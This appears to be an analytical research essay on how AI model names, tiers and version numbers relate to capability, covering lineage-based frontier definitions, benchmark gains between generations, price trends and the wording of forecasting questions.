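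Without that rule, a distilled model counts in New York only if it passes 10^26 operations, like any other model. The European guidelines also exclude the computation used to train the teacher, though a developer must count the computation used to generate private training data. A student model that takes 2 × 10^24 operations to train, on answers that took 5 × 10^23 to generate, has a total of 2.5 × 10^24, even if its teacher took 10^26. If the developer had started from the teacher's weights instead, the total would include the full 10^26. Publicly available answers add nothing to the total, because developers may be unable to tell them apart from other public text.

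Cooley noted in March that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Anyone borrowing California's or New York's definition should check that the statute is still in force.

### Testing the lineage rule

A lineage rule starts with a list of accepted frontier models and adds their successors. In its simplest form, it counts a direct successor of a frontier model in the top tier as a frontier model. Two of the four meanings of "successor" are of little use here, because new settings would add only variants of models already on the list, and outsiders often can't check for further training. The other two, tier and product replacement, are public, but the developer controls them.

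The wording leaves another choice open, because "in the top tier" can describe either the old model or the new one. If it describes the old model, the rule follows a named tier, such as Opus or Sol, even after the developer adds a higher one. If it describes the new model, the rule follows whichever tier is highest. The table tests both readings against the previous section's standard, that a frontier model is within three points of the best at release. It assumes that the list already includes the earlier Opus models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

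| Model | Points behind the best | Follows the named tier | Follows the top position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | wrongly out | wrongly out |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | wrongly out | in |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | in | wrongly out |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | wrongly out | in |
| GPT-6 Sol | over 5 | wrongly in | out |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0 | wrongly out | in |

GPT-6 Sol, the weak successor, was only about a point better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the September scores, while the best models had moved well ahead. It still qualifies under a rule that follows the Sol tier, but not under one that follows the top position, because OpenAI had released Astra 19 days earlier. If Astra had been released a month later, GPT-6 Sol would have been OpenAI's top model and would have qualified under both rules.

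Such mistakes can also persist, since each model that qualifies passes its status on to its successor. Suppose each new model in a line has a 90% chance of keeping up with the frontier, and a line that falls behind doesn't recover. After five releases, the line has only a 59% chance of still being at the frontier, but its newest model would still qualify under the rule. A question writer could limit these mistakes by requiring a fresh capability test every year.

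A developer's first frontier model can't qualify by lineage, however good it is, because none of the developer's earlier models qualified. R1 came within three points of the leader, but its predecessor, V3, had been almost ten points behind, so R1 fails the lineage test. The obvious remedy is to judge the first frontier model in a line by its score and use lineage only for its successors.

New tiers cause the most trouble. Anthropic introduced Fable above Opus in June 2026, at twice the price. Fable 5 set a record on the ECI, but it had no predecessor in its own tier, so a rule based on succession within named tiers excludes it. That rule also excludes Fable 5.2, because no earlier Fable model was ever on the list. A rule based on succession at the top of a developer's range includes both Fable models but wrongly excludes Opus 5. Under this second rule, any developer can remove a good model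 from the list by releasing a new one above it.

A rule that accepts both the new top model and the next model in the old top tier would include Fable 5, Astra and Opus 5, but also GPT-6 Sol. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol were each the next model in a tier that had led its company's range until the company added a higher one. A rule therefore needs their scores to distinguish them. Opus 5 was a point behind the best model, and GPT-6 Sol was more than five points behind.

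## What model names and version numbers encode

Outsiders who apply a lineage rule mostly do it by reading names. They know that Opus 5 follows Opus 4.8 because Anthropic calls both models Opus. A name criterion counts a model as frontier if its name has a number or tier word that its developer uses for its best models. This is easy to apply on release day, but it only works while those names still mark the developer's best models. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic added a tier above their previous top tier.

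### The parts of a name

A full description of a tested model would have at least seven parts: the developer, the series (such as GPT or Claude), the generation, the tier, the snapshot date, the reasoning effort and the product it ran in. Names in use contain only some of these parts. The table breaks down seven such names.

| Name | Series | Number | Tier | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | GPT | 4 | – | "o" for "omni"; snapshot date |
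| o3-pro | o | 3 | – | "pro" for more computation per answer |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude | 4.8 | Opus | – |
| gpt-6.1-terra | GPT | 6.1 | Terra | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on Pro | GPT | 5.6 | Sol | product (Codex); subscription (Pro) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max with fallback) | Claude | 5.1 | Fable | effort (max); a second model answers some requests |
| Nano Banana Pro | – | – | Pro | nickname |

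The fifth name comes from *Pro Max Ultra Fable Sol*, Techstackups' guide to model names, where it is an example of a phrase that mixes a model, an app and a payment plan. (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.) According to the guide, Nano Banana Pro is Google's nickname for Gemini 3 Pro Image, and the nickname leaves out the series and version number.

Only one of the seven names includes a date, and only one includes the effort setting. TrustList's *GPT-6.1 Terra* lists six effort settings for that model, from "none" to "max", with "medium" as the default. Developers may not use the default in their own tests. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's highest score across effort settings, so a customer who uses the default may get worse results.

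### From GPT-4o to Sol, Terra and Luna

Before June 2026, a reader needed to know OpenAI's history to put its models in order. The "o" in GPT-4o, from May 2024, refers to the model's ability to handle text, images and sound. The "o" in o1, from later that year, marks the reasoning series, which skipped from o1 to o3. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, less than two months after GPT-4.5, so sorting them by number gave the wrong order. *Future-Proof Naming*, an essay on product names, describes these names as having "mixed product, model family, generation, and capability".

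GPT-5 merged the two series, but its name meant different things in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. In ChatGPT it covered every model behind the router, including smaller ones that took over when a user reached a usage limit. Programmers who used the API reached the reasoning model directly. OpenAI also kept training the router on data such as how often users switched models. Someone who asked "GPT-5" the same question twice in ChatGPT, a month apart, could therefore have received answers from different models, and a tester using the API might have been unable to reproduce either answer.

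With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced a naming scheme that separates the version number from the tier. It called Sol, Terra and Luna "durable capability tiers" and said the family gave customers clearer choices between intelligence, speed and cost. *Future-Proof Naming* describes the separation as a good decision but questions the tier names. They seem to be ordered by mass (Moon, Earth, Sun), but the essay's author first read them as distances from Earth, which would put Terra at the bottom and Luna in the middle.

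The tiers soon moved apart, as OpenAI had said they could.

| Tier | Releases, June to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Astra | GPT-6 (September 3), GPT-6.2 (November 17) |
| Sol | GPT-5.6 (June 26), GPT-6 (September 22), GPT-6.1 (September 29), GPT-6.2 (November 17) |
| Terra | GPT-5.6 (June 26), GPT-6.1 (October 26) |
| Luna | GPT-5.6 (June 26), GPT-6 (September 22) |

A researcher who writes "per generation" has to choose whether every new version number marks a generation or only a new whole number does. Under the first definition, OpenAI went through four generations in less than five months, and the GPT-6 generation of Sol lasted a week. Under the second, GPT-5.6 belongs to the same generation as GPT-5, although OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol "a next-generation model" in the title of its announcement.

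### A tier above the flagship

In June, OpenAI described Sol as its flagship and Terra as its model for everyday work. Ten weeks later it put Astra above Sol. *Future-Proof Naming*, which treats Sol as OpenAI's top tier, had already asked what could come after the Sun and pointed out that few people know how massive any other star is. "Astra" is Latin for "stars", so even customers who know Latin can't tell from the name that Astra is more capable than Sol.

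Sol also moved down OpenAI's range, even though the November Sol was a better model than the June one. When GPT-6.2 came out in November, OpenAI called Sol its model "for everyday work", which had been Terra's role in June. Sol's price had also fallen, to less than the $2.50/$15 that OpenAI set for GPT-5.6 Terra in June.

A chart of "Sol over time" would therefore show OpenAI's best model until September 3 and its second tier from then on, and readers could not tell from the name that the tier had changed.

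### One Anthropic model, two names

The order of Anthropic's older tiers was easier to guess from their names, since a haiku is a short poem, a sonnet is longer and an opus is a major work. *Future-Proof Naming* points out that a "magnum opus" leaves little room for anything greater. This became a problem when Anthropic built something greater. In April 2026 it gave a limited group of cybersecurity specialists and infrastructure companies access to Claude Mythos Preview. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the users who already had the preview.

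Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, in a "Mythos-class" tier above Opus. Anthropic says it gave them different names because their safeguards differ. Fable comes from the Latin *fabula* (story), which is close in meaning to the Greek *mythos*. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for requests apparently meant to distill the model. When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user is notified. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable 5 performed practically the same as Mythos 5 in the rest.

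A list of frontier models that includes both names therefore counts one model twice. Yet the names aren't interchangeable in tests. If 5% of the questions on a broad test go to Opus 4.8, and it scores 20 points lower on them than Fable 5 would have, the total falls by only one point. But on a biology test, where the classifiers may flag most of the questions, the score for "Fable 5" could largely reflect Opus 4.8's answers.

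Evaluators handle this differently. Willison records that Artificial Analysis adds "with fallback" to its label for Fable 5.1. On a health benchmark, OpenAI had Opus 5 answer the questions that Fable 5.1 refused. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, the published results for Fable 5.2 leave out nine tasks that used a fallback model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). These choices are all reasonable, but they can produce different scores for the same model.

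The names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do not reliably identify which safeguards are in place. Anthropic's announcement describes a program for biologists. In one passage, the company offers them Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. In another, it lists the same researchers among the future users of Mythos 5. "Mythos 5" can therefore refer to at least two sets of safeguards, and a safety researcher would need to know which set a test used.

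Opus stopped being the name of Anthropic's top tier on June 9. Until then, "the newest Opus" was a workable definition of the company's best model on general sale. Afterward, that definition held only during the seven weeks in the autumn when Opus 5.5 was ahead.

The number 5 is also hard to interpret. There had been no Fable 1 to 4, so Anthropic must have taken the number from the Claude series as a whole, where Opus had reached 4.8. Sonnet 5 followed later in June and Opus 5 in July. "Claude 5" was therefore at least four models with three release dates, which caused problems for betting markets on its release date.

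### Missing numbers and reused words

Some version numbers exist for one kind of model and not for another. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares its model with GPT-5.2 Thinking and states that there is no GPT-5.3 Thinking. There was a GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI combined its abilities with better reasoning in GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*. A researcher who halved the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 to get the gain per version would be counting a reasoning model that never existed. The Decoder also reports that the model was called GPT-5.4 in the API and GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, so someone compiling a list of models might count it twice.

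One name can also cover more than one version. In a footnote to the scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that "GPT-5.6 Sol" refers to the version in the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, and that the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is "slightly different". It doesn't describe the difference. Early reviews can have a similar problem. Some testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a task. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI thought some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements to the model. If so, their reviews of GPT-6.2 describe an earlier version than the one customers used.

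Everyday words cause more confusion than invented ones because developers reuse them for different things. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI says that users on the Pro plan, among others, will get GPT-6 Astra Pro, so "Pro" refers to both a subscription plan and a model in the same sentence. When OpenAI announced Sol, Terra and Luna in *Introducing GPT-5.6 series* on its developer forum, one reader wondered whether the Pro models would now be called "Nova or similar", but OpenAI kept "Pro". The table compares three such words, mostly using the meanings that Techstackups collected in the summer of 2026.

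| Word | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | a stronger version of a model; also two subscriptions, at $100 and $200 a month | the cheapest paid subscription, at $20 a month | a model tier; also a subscription |
| Max | an effort setting | an effort setting; also a subscription, from $100 a month | part of the name of a research tool |
| Ultra | a mode in which a model directs several agents | "ultracode", a coding mode that allows several agents | a subscription; formerly the largest Gemini model |

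The GPT-5.5 Pro model costs $30/$180, six times as much per token as GPT-5.5. A note that someone tested "GPT-5.5 on Pro" probably refers to the Pro subscription, but a reader could easily take it to mean the model.

### Why developers choose these names

Developers choose names partly for the expectations they create. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company promoted Astra as a generational leap toward artificial general intelligence, and a name like "GPT-5.7" would have suited that message poorly. The leap shows on some tests but not others. In OpenAI's own results, Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, compared with 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two were almost level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

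A smaller version number lowers expectations for a release. The clearest case is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had reportedly meant to be GPT-5. The number carried some information, since OpenAI saved "5" for a better model. But the size of a step in the number is not a reliable guide to the size of the improvement. On the Artificial Analysis index, the step from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol brought a much larger gain than the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra had at Astra's launch.

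Developers use tier words, by contrast, to sort customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* recommends that model for high-volume jobs such as copying invoice details into accounting software. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, recommended Fable 5 for customers' "most challenging work", as Nolan reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). A company that processes a million invoices cares about fractions of a cent, while a law firm with one difficult contract may not care about the price at all, so a developer can earn more by selling them different models. Adding a new word for the top tier also lets the developer charge more without raising the price of its existing models. Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Opus 4.8, and Astra at two and a half times the promotional price of Sol. Penn defended Fable 5's price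 in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* by saying that a more capable model can cost less per task.

The developers mention none of this when they explain their names, but the reasons they do give are believable. Mythos 5 does answer requests that Fable 5 passes to another model, and customers need some way to know which they are buying. OpenAI's aim of making choices clearer is also reasonable, and at any given time its tiers do make the range easier to understand. Researchers have a harder time because they compare models across months or years, and developers have little commercial reason to keep a tier word in the same position for that long. *Future-Proof Naming* suggests that distinctive metaphors make this worse. They feel personal and look good in a press release, but the company has to stretch them whenever the range changes.

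### What a name establishes, and what to record beside it

A model's name usually identifies its developer, even though none of the seven names above includes the developer's name. Within one tier of the current schemes, a higher number means a later model. Among OpenAI models with the same number, the tier words show how OpenAI ranks them, but readers have to look up the order of the words.

Together these facts give a partial ranking. Let n be a model's number and t the rank of its tier. Model A ranks above model B if

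n(A) ≥ n(B) and t(A) ≥ t(B)

with at least one of the two strictly greater. This assumes that a newer model in the same tier is no worse than the old one, which is usually true of overall scores. The ten OpenAI models in the table of releases form 45 pairs, and the rule ranks 38 of them. In the other seven, one model has the higher number and the other has the higher tier.

Those seven include many of the comparisons that buyers and researchers care about, such as GPT-6 Astra against the later GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Test results for these pairs are mixed. GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly behind Astra on the main Artificial Analysis index. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Terra, two tiers lower and less than eight weeks newer than Astra, matched it on Agents' Last Exam at medium effort, with a price per token one-tenth of Astra's. Version numbers don't rank models from different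 developers, so the 6 in GPT-6 doesn't put it one step ahead of Claude Opus 5.

Anyone who publishes a result should therefore record at least four things in addition to the model's name. The table uses GPT-6.1 Terra as an example, with details from TrustList.

| What to record | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| API identifier | gpt-6.1-terra | the same name may refer to another version in a chat product |
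| Dates of release and test | October 26, 2026; the day of the test | a developer may change what an undated name refers to |
| Effort setting | medium | the model has six settings |
| List price on the day of the test | $1/$5, with cached input at $0.05 | prices change while names stay the same |

If a result has to be repeatable, the API identifier is the most important detail to record, preferably a dated one where the developer offers it. For tests in a chat product, the tester should also record the product's name and the subscription used. OpenAI warns that its benchmark results may differ from what people see in ChatGPT, because the standing instructions and available tools are different. For Fable models, the tester should also record which model served as the fallback and how many answers came from it, using the notices Anthropic sends with those answers.

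A release date can also need a note about later availability. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended it on June 12 because of a US government directive, and restored it later. June 9 is the correct release date, but a ranking of the models available to the public in mid-June would have to exclude Fable 5.

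## Measuring the gain from one generation to the next

GPT-6's improvement over GPT-5.6 can look large or disappointing, depending on which models from each release we compare.

### Four ways to pair models

Let a be an old model, b its successor and S the score on some index. The gain is S(b) − S(a), and there are at least four ways to choose b:

- Number and tier: b is the next generation's model in the same tier as a.
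- Top of the range: a and b are the highest-tier models of their generations.
- Equal price: b is the best newer model that costs no more than a.
- Equal time: b is the developer's best model a fixed time after the release of a.

A company that always buys Sol will care most about the first gain, and a company with a fixed budget about the third. The second shows how much the developer's best product has improved. Only the fourth measures the rate of improvement, because the others don't account for how long the gain took. The equal-price rule uses "no more than" because two models rarely have exactly the same price.

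### The successors of GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol was the top model in OpenAI's range when it went on general sale on July 9, 2026. Its successor is GPT-6 Sol if models are matched by name, or GPT-6 Astra if they are matched by position at the top of the range. Neither has the same price as GPT-5.6 Sol. The table uses the scores that Artificial Analysis published on September 29, with every model at maximum effort. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4/$20 by then.

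| Pairing | Successor | List price | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and tier | GPT-6 Sol | $2/$10 | 1 |
| Top of the range | GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | 6 |
| Equal price or less | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2/$10 | 5 |
| Three months later | GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | 6 |

The published scores are whole numbers, so each gain could be off by about a point. That matters little for the six-point gain, but the one-point gain could be almost nothing.

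From September 22 to 28, the best OpenAI model at or below GPT-5.6 Sol's price was GPT-6 Sol, and the gain was one point. GPT-6.1 Sol then raised the gain to five. A buyer willing to switch companies could have done better with Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on September 22 at exactly $4/$20. It scored one point above Astra on the October version of the index, which suggests a gain of roughly seven points at GPT-5.6 Sol's price.

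The equal-time result depends on the interval. One month after GPT-5.6 Sol's release, OpenAI offered no better model, so the gain was zero, but after two months it was six points.

Effort settings can affect the measured gain as much as the choice of which models to compare. On the October index, Artificial Analysis gives Astra 57 points at maximum effort, 52 at medium (the default) and 43 at low. Testing the old model at maximum effort and the new one at its default would hide most of a six-point gain. Claude Opus 5.5 has an even wider range, from 35 at low effort to 58 at maximum, which costs ten times as much per task.

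Even with the models and settings fixed, the gain depends on the version of the index. Astra tied with GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 points on the day it launched, so the top-of-the-range gain was zero. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two harder tests of professional work, dropped a science test on which the best models scored near the maximum, and gave more weight to private questions. The September 9 version of its launch article put Astra at 53 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 47 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Comparing Astra's new score with GPT-5.6 Sol's old one would give a loss of eight points.

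The six-point gain is probably more informative, since a test on which both models score near the maximum can't show much difference between them. But no set of tests is uniquely correct. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a four-point gain for the same two models, from 162 to 166, on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. Lee's breakdown by subject gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

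### The successors of Claude Opus 4.8

Epoch AI published scores for all the relevant Claude models on September 1, 2026. Its table gives one score per model and no effort setting. Opus 4.8, released on May 28 at $5/$25, scores 157.7.

| Pairing | Successor | List price | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and tier | Claude Opus 5 | $5/$25 | 3.9 |
| Top of the range | Claude Fable 5 | $10/$50 | 4.8 |
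| Equal price or less | Claude Opus 5 | $5/$25 | 3.9 |
| Three months later | Claude Fable 5 | $10/$50 | 4.8 |

Here the choice of which models to compare makes little difference. Anthropic kept the price of Opus the same, so Opus 5 succeeds Opus 4.8 by both name and price. Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 5 and scores less than a point higher, a difference well within the uncertainty. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 runs from about 0.3 to 7.4 points.

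Comparing each new Claude model with the one released just before it would have given misleading results. Anthropic released Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in that order, so the measured gains would have been 4.8, −6.6 and 5.7 points. The 6.6-point drop only reflects Sonnet being a lower tier than Fable.

OpenAI's six-point gain can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 4.8 because the two tables use different indexes. On the ECI, OpenAI's top-of-the-range gain is four points, slightly less than Anthropic's. The indexes also rate particular models differently. The ECI puts Opus 5 half a point above GPT-5.6 Sol, while Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* puts it four points above, at 51 to 47.

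### Small steps and long gaps

If capability rises at a steady rate, the gain from one release to the next is roughly

gain = rate per year × years between releases

If models improve by 14 points a year, a developer that releases one model a year gains 14 points per release. A developer that releases one a month gains about 1.2 points per release, too small a difference to measure on most benchmarks. The monthly releases look much less impressive, although their users are never worse off than the annual developer's customers and usually have a better model.

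Anthropic's Opus series shows how irregular the steps can be.

| Step | Days | Gain on the ECI | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 → 4.1 | 75 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Opus 4.1 → 4.5 | 111 | 5.5 | 18 |
| Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 73 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Opus 4.6 → 4.7 | 70 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Opus 4.7 → 4.8 | 42 | 1.8 | 16 |
| Opus 4.8 → 5 | 57 | 3.9 | 25 |
| Opus 4 → 5 | 428 | 18.6 | 16 |

Opus 5 beat Opus 4.5 by almost 12 points, a gain customers would have seen in one step if Anthropic had skipped versions 4.6 to 4.8. But someone who looked only at Opus 4.7 in April 2026 could have concluded that the company was running out of ways to improve its models.

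Dividing each gain by its time gap is only a partial remedy because it magnifies errors over short gaps. A two-point error in the step from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would change the yearly rate by 17 points, while the same error over the whole series would change it by less than two.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4 and o3

On the ECI, GPT-5 was a very large leap over GPT-4, the previous generation implied by its name. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and the original GPT-4 scores 126.2, a gain of almost 24 points. GPT-4 led the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free ChatGPT of that time, by only about 13 points. Many commentators nevertheless found GPT-5 underwhelming when it came out in August 2025, and some took it as a sign that AI progress was stalling.

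But by then nobody who followed the field closely was still using the original GPT-4. They had been using o3 since April, and GPT-5 scored only 2.9 points higher than o3.

GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 and o3 at similar yearly rates. It came 29 months after GPT-4 and less than four months after o3, so the gains work out at 9.9 and 9.5 points a year, respectively. The gain over o3 was small mainly because so little time separated the two releases. Ten models, including GPT-5, had set a new overall ECI record since GPT-4, raising it by an average of 2.4 points each time.

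The critics were partly right. At 14 points a year, four months should bring more than four points, so GPT-5's gain over o3 was a little low. This seems to be because o3 was unusually good for its date. It was more than a point above Epoch's trend line, while GPT-5 was almost exactly on it. The gain between two models, whether large or small, is weak evidence about the pace of progress.

GPT-4 also had an unusually long time to become the standard reference point. According to Epoch AI, it led the ECI for roughly a year, and no later model has held the lead for much more than three months. People who expect each new version number to feel like as big a step as GPT-4 are expecting a year or more of progress from models that now arrive every few weeks.

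### Progress per calendar year

Epoch AI plots scores against release dates, so it does not have to choose which generations to compare. It fits straight lines through the scores of models that set a record at release. The lines rise by about 14 points a year for reasoning models (September 2024 to June 2026) and about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models (March 2023 to February 2025).

According to Epoch AI, only the differences between ECI scores are meaningful. When it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with about 50% success. If that still held, a 14-point gain over one year would correspond to a time horizon about seven times as long.

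The comparison between 14 and 6 depends on how Epoch splits the series. Five of the ten non-reasoning record-setters, including GPT-4.5, scored lower than a reasoning model that was already out, so they would not count as records in a single series. The table below gives the slopes under other choices, all calculated from Epoch's scores.

| Models in the fit | Slope in points per year |
|---|---|
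| Non-reasoning record-setters, 2023–2025 | 6.4 |
| Reasoning record-setters, 2024–2026 | 14.2 |
| Overall record-setters before the first reasoning models | 2.3 |
| All overall record-setters, 2023–2026 | 13.6 |

Without the split, the early slope falls to 2.3, so the acceleration looks even sharper. But that figure comes from only five models, and GPT-4's long lead strongly affects it. A single line through the whole period hides the acceleration. It has nearly the same slope as the reasoning line, because 13 of its 18 models are reasoning models, but it puts GPT-4 about nine points too low.

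Neither slope includes the jump between the two lines. On September 12, 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the new line starts almost five points above the old one, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. Reporting only "14 instead of 6" omits this one-time gain, while fitting a single line spreads it over several years.

Epoch's sorting rule is also rough, because for simplicity it treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Moonshot's original Kimi K2, from July 2025, answered without extended reasoning and scored 140.6, three points above GPT-4.5. If Epoch had counted it as non-reasoning, it would have set a record among those models and made the slower line somewhat steeper. The gap between 14 and 6 is large enough that it would remain, but the estimates are not reliable to the second digit.

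The newest scores fit the faster trend. The line, extended past its last model, reaches 165.3 on September 3, 2026, the day of Astra's release, and Lee gives Astra 166. The match may be slightly less close than it looks, because Epoch recalculates all the scores together when it adds data. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 161.1 in the September 1 table to 162 in Lee's. The line reaches 170 on January 1, 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setter.

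Epoch has since changed its method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a version that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. This should help most with small gains, where the models' separate uncertainty intervals nearly always overlap.

A deeper objection is that capability may have no natural unit. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that meaningful rates require a scale with consistent intervals, like seconds or degrees, and that no existing measure of AI capability provides one. Epoch intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI. But someone could keep every model in the same order while stretching the top of the scale and compressing the bottom, which would increase the acceleration, or doing the reverse, which could eliminate it.

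This is a good reason not to treat 14 and 6 as physical measurements, but it is less of a problem for the pairings. However we stretch the scale, GPT-6 Astra still improves on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than GPT-6 Sol does, because Astra scores higher. Dates don't depend on the scale either, so GPT-4's lead still lasted a year.

Artificial Analysis scores are also hard to compare across eras, and its frequent changes of tests make this harder. In October it launched a separate Progress Index, which it describes as a single scale for comparing models released years apart. The Progress Index is a better choice than the Intelligence Index for measuring gains over more than a few months.

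### The price of a fixed capability

Two further measures of progress use price. The first is how fast the price of a given level of capability falls, and the second is how fast the capability available at a given price rises.

Epoch AI used the first approach in a study with data up to February 2025. For each milestone, such as GPT-4's score on a benchmark, it found the cheapest model that reached that score at each date and fitted a trend to the prices. Across six benchmarks, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the milestone.

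GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, is a typical example. GPT-4 got 33% right in March 2023 at a blended price of $37.50 per million tokens. Epoch's blended prices assume three input tokens for every output token. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi-4 model got 53% right at 12 cents per million tokens. The fitted decline in the price of matching GPT-4's score is about 40-fold a year.

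The steepest rates of decline come from short periods. The lowest price for a model matching GPT-4o's score on the same test fell about 60-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to 12 cents. Epoch's trend line through the four models involved implies a fall of nearly 900-fold a year, but the data cover less than a year. Epoch warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not persist.

The ECI and OpenAI's prices give a rougher estimate for the following year. GPT-5 launched at $1.25/$10, or $3.44 with Epoch's mix. Just under a year later, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored six points higher than GPT-5 on the ECI, to $0.20/$1.20, or $0.45 with the same mix. The price of GPT-5's level therefore fell roughly eightfold or more. The true decline may be larger, because another company may have offered the same level for less.

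These figures are prices per token, so they don't reflect changes in how many tokens a model uses. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* charts cost per task, which is closer to what customers pay, for models above fixed thresholds on its Progress Index.

### The capability of a fixed price

The Opus line is a convenient example of the second approach, since every version from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 cost $5/$25. The score at that price rose by 11.6 points in eight months, or about 17 a year, slightly faster than the record-setting trend. The price of processing the same text was not perfectly constant, because Opus 4.7 changed the tokenizer.

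Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's November release, scores 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. The list price for that level of capability had fallen from $10/$50 to $2/$10 in 75 days, and OpenAI's score at the $2/$10 price had risen by two points since GPT-6.1 Sol.

Neither figure is a sensible basis for a long forecast. If a fivefold price cut in 75 days were repeated all year, the price would fall about 2,500-fold. The cut looks so fast because OpenAI sold Astra's level of capability only at the top of its range in early September and then offered it in a cheaper tier, which it can't do with the same capability every 75 days.

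### Why the best model need not get cheaper

The price of the best model may not fall even when the price of a fixed capability does. Let p(c, t) be the lowest price at date t of a model that scores at least c. Epoch's study tracks p with c held constant. The price of the best model is p(F(t), t), where F(t) is the highest score so far, so both the date and the capability change.

Suppose the price of reaching any given score falls tenfold a year, and the best score rises by 14 points a year. Suppose also that, at any one date, 14 extra points multiply the price by ten. The two effects cancel, so the best model costs the same every year. If 14 extra points multiply the price by 20 instead, the best model doubles in price each year, even though the price of reaching any existing score still falls tenfold.

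With Epoch's mix of tokens, GPT-5 cost $3.44 when it set the ECI record in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 cost $20 when it set the record in June 2026. The record-holder's price rose almost sixfold in ten months, while the price of GPT-5's level of performance fell to about an eighth over roughly the same period.

Capability at a fixed price of $5/$25 can rise every month without limiting what a developer charges for a higher tier, such as Fable.

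Total spending can rise for a similar reason. Woolf notes that Vercel's customers spent more in total even as their average cost per token fell.

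## Writing forecasting questions that survive a change of name

A researcher who compares the wrong two models can redo the comparison, but forecasters can't change a question's wording once people have bet on it. Question writers often draft that wording a year or more before the model exists, when even the developer may not have chosen a name.

### Questions tied to a name

The day after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, H559 (2023) opened the question *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. More than 1,200 people took part, and the question settled on August 7, 2025, a week before the crowd's last predicted date. Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024) had 113 forecasters and settled on the same day.

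Both questions depended partly on a branding decision. If OpenAI had followed its reported plan to release GPT-4.5 as "GPT-5", the first question would have resolved by February 27, 2025, even though the model itself would have been the same. A forecaster who predicted OpenAI's training schedule perfectly but expected it to use the planned name would have been wrong by 161 days.

After GPT-5 came out, 17 forecasters on Metaculus expected GPT-6 in May 2027, with a range from October 2026 to November 2027. OpenAI used the name on September 3, 2026. The forecasters may have underestimated the pace of progress, or only OpenAI's willingness to use a new number, and we can't tell which from the date.

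An earlier survey asked participants to predict how the best system based on GPT-4.5 would score on seven tests six months after the first model with that name came out. If OpenAI had never used the name, none of these forecasts would have resolved. The six-month wait allowed for improvements after release, but the judge would have needed to know which later systems were based on GPT-4.5, which outsiders often can't find out. By the time the six months ended, on August 27, 2025, GPT-5 had already been out for twenty days.

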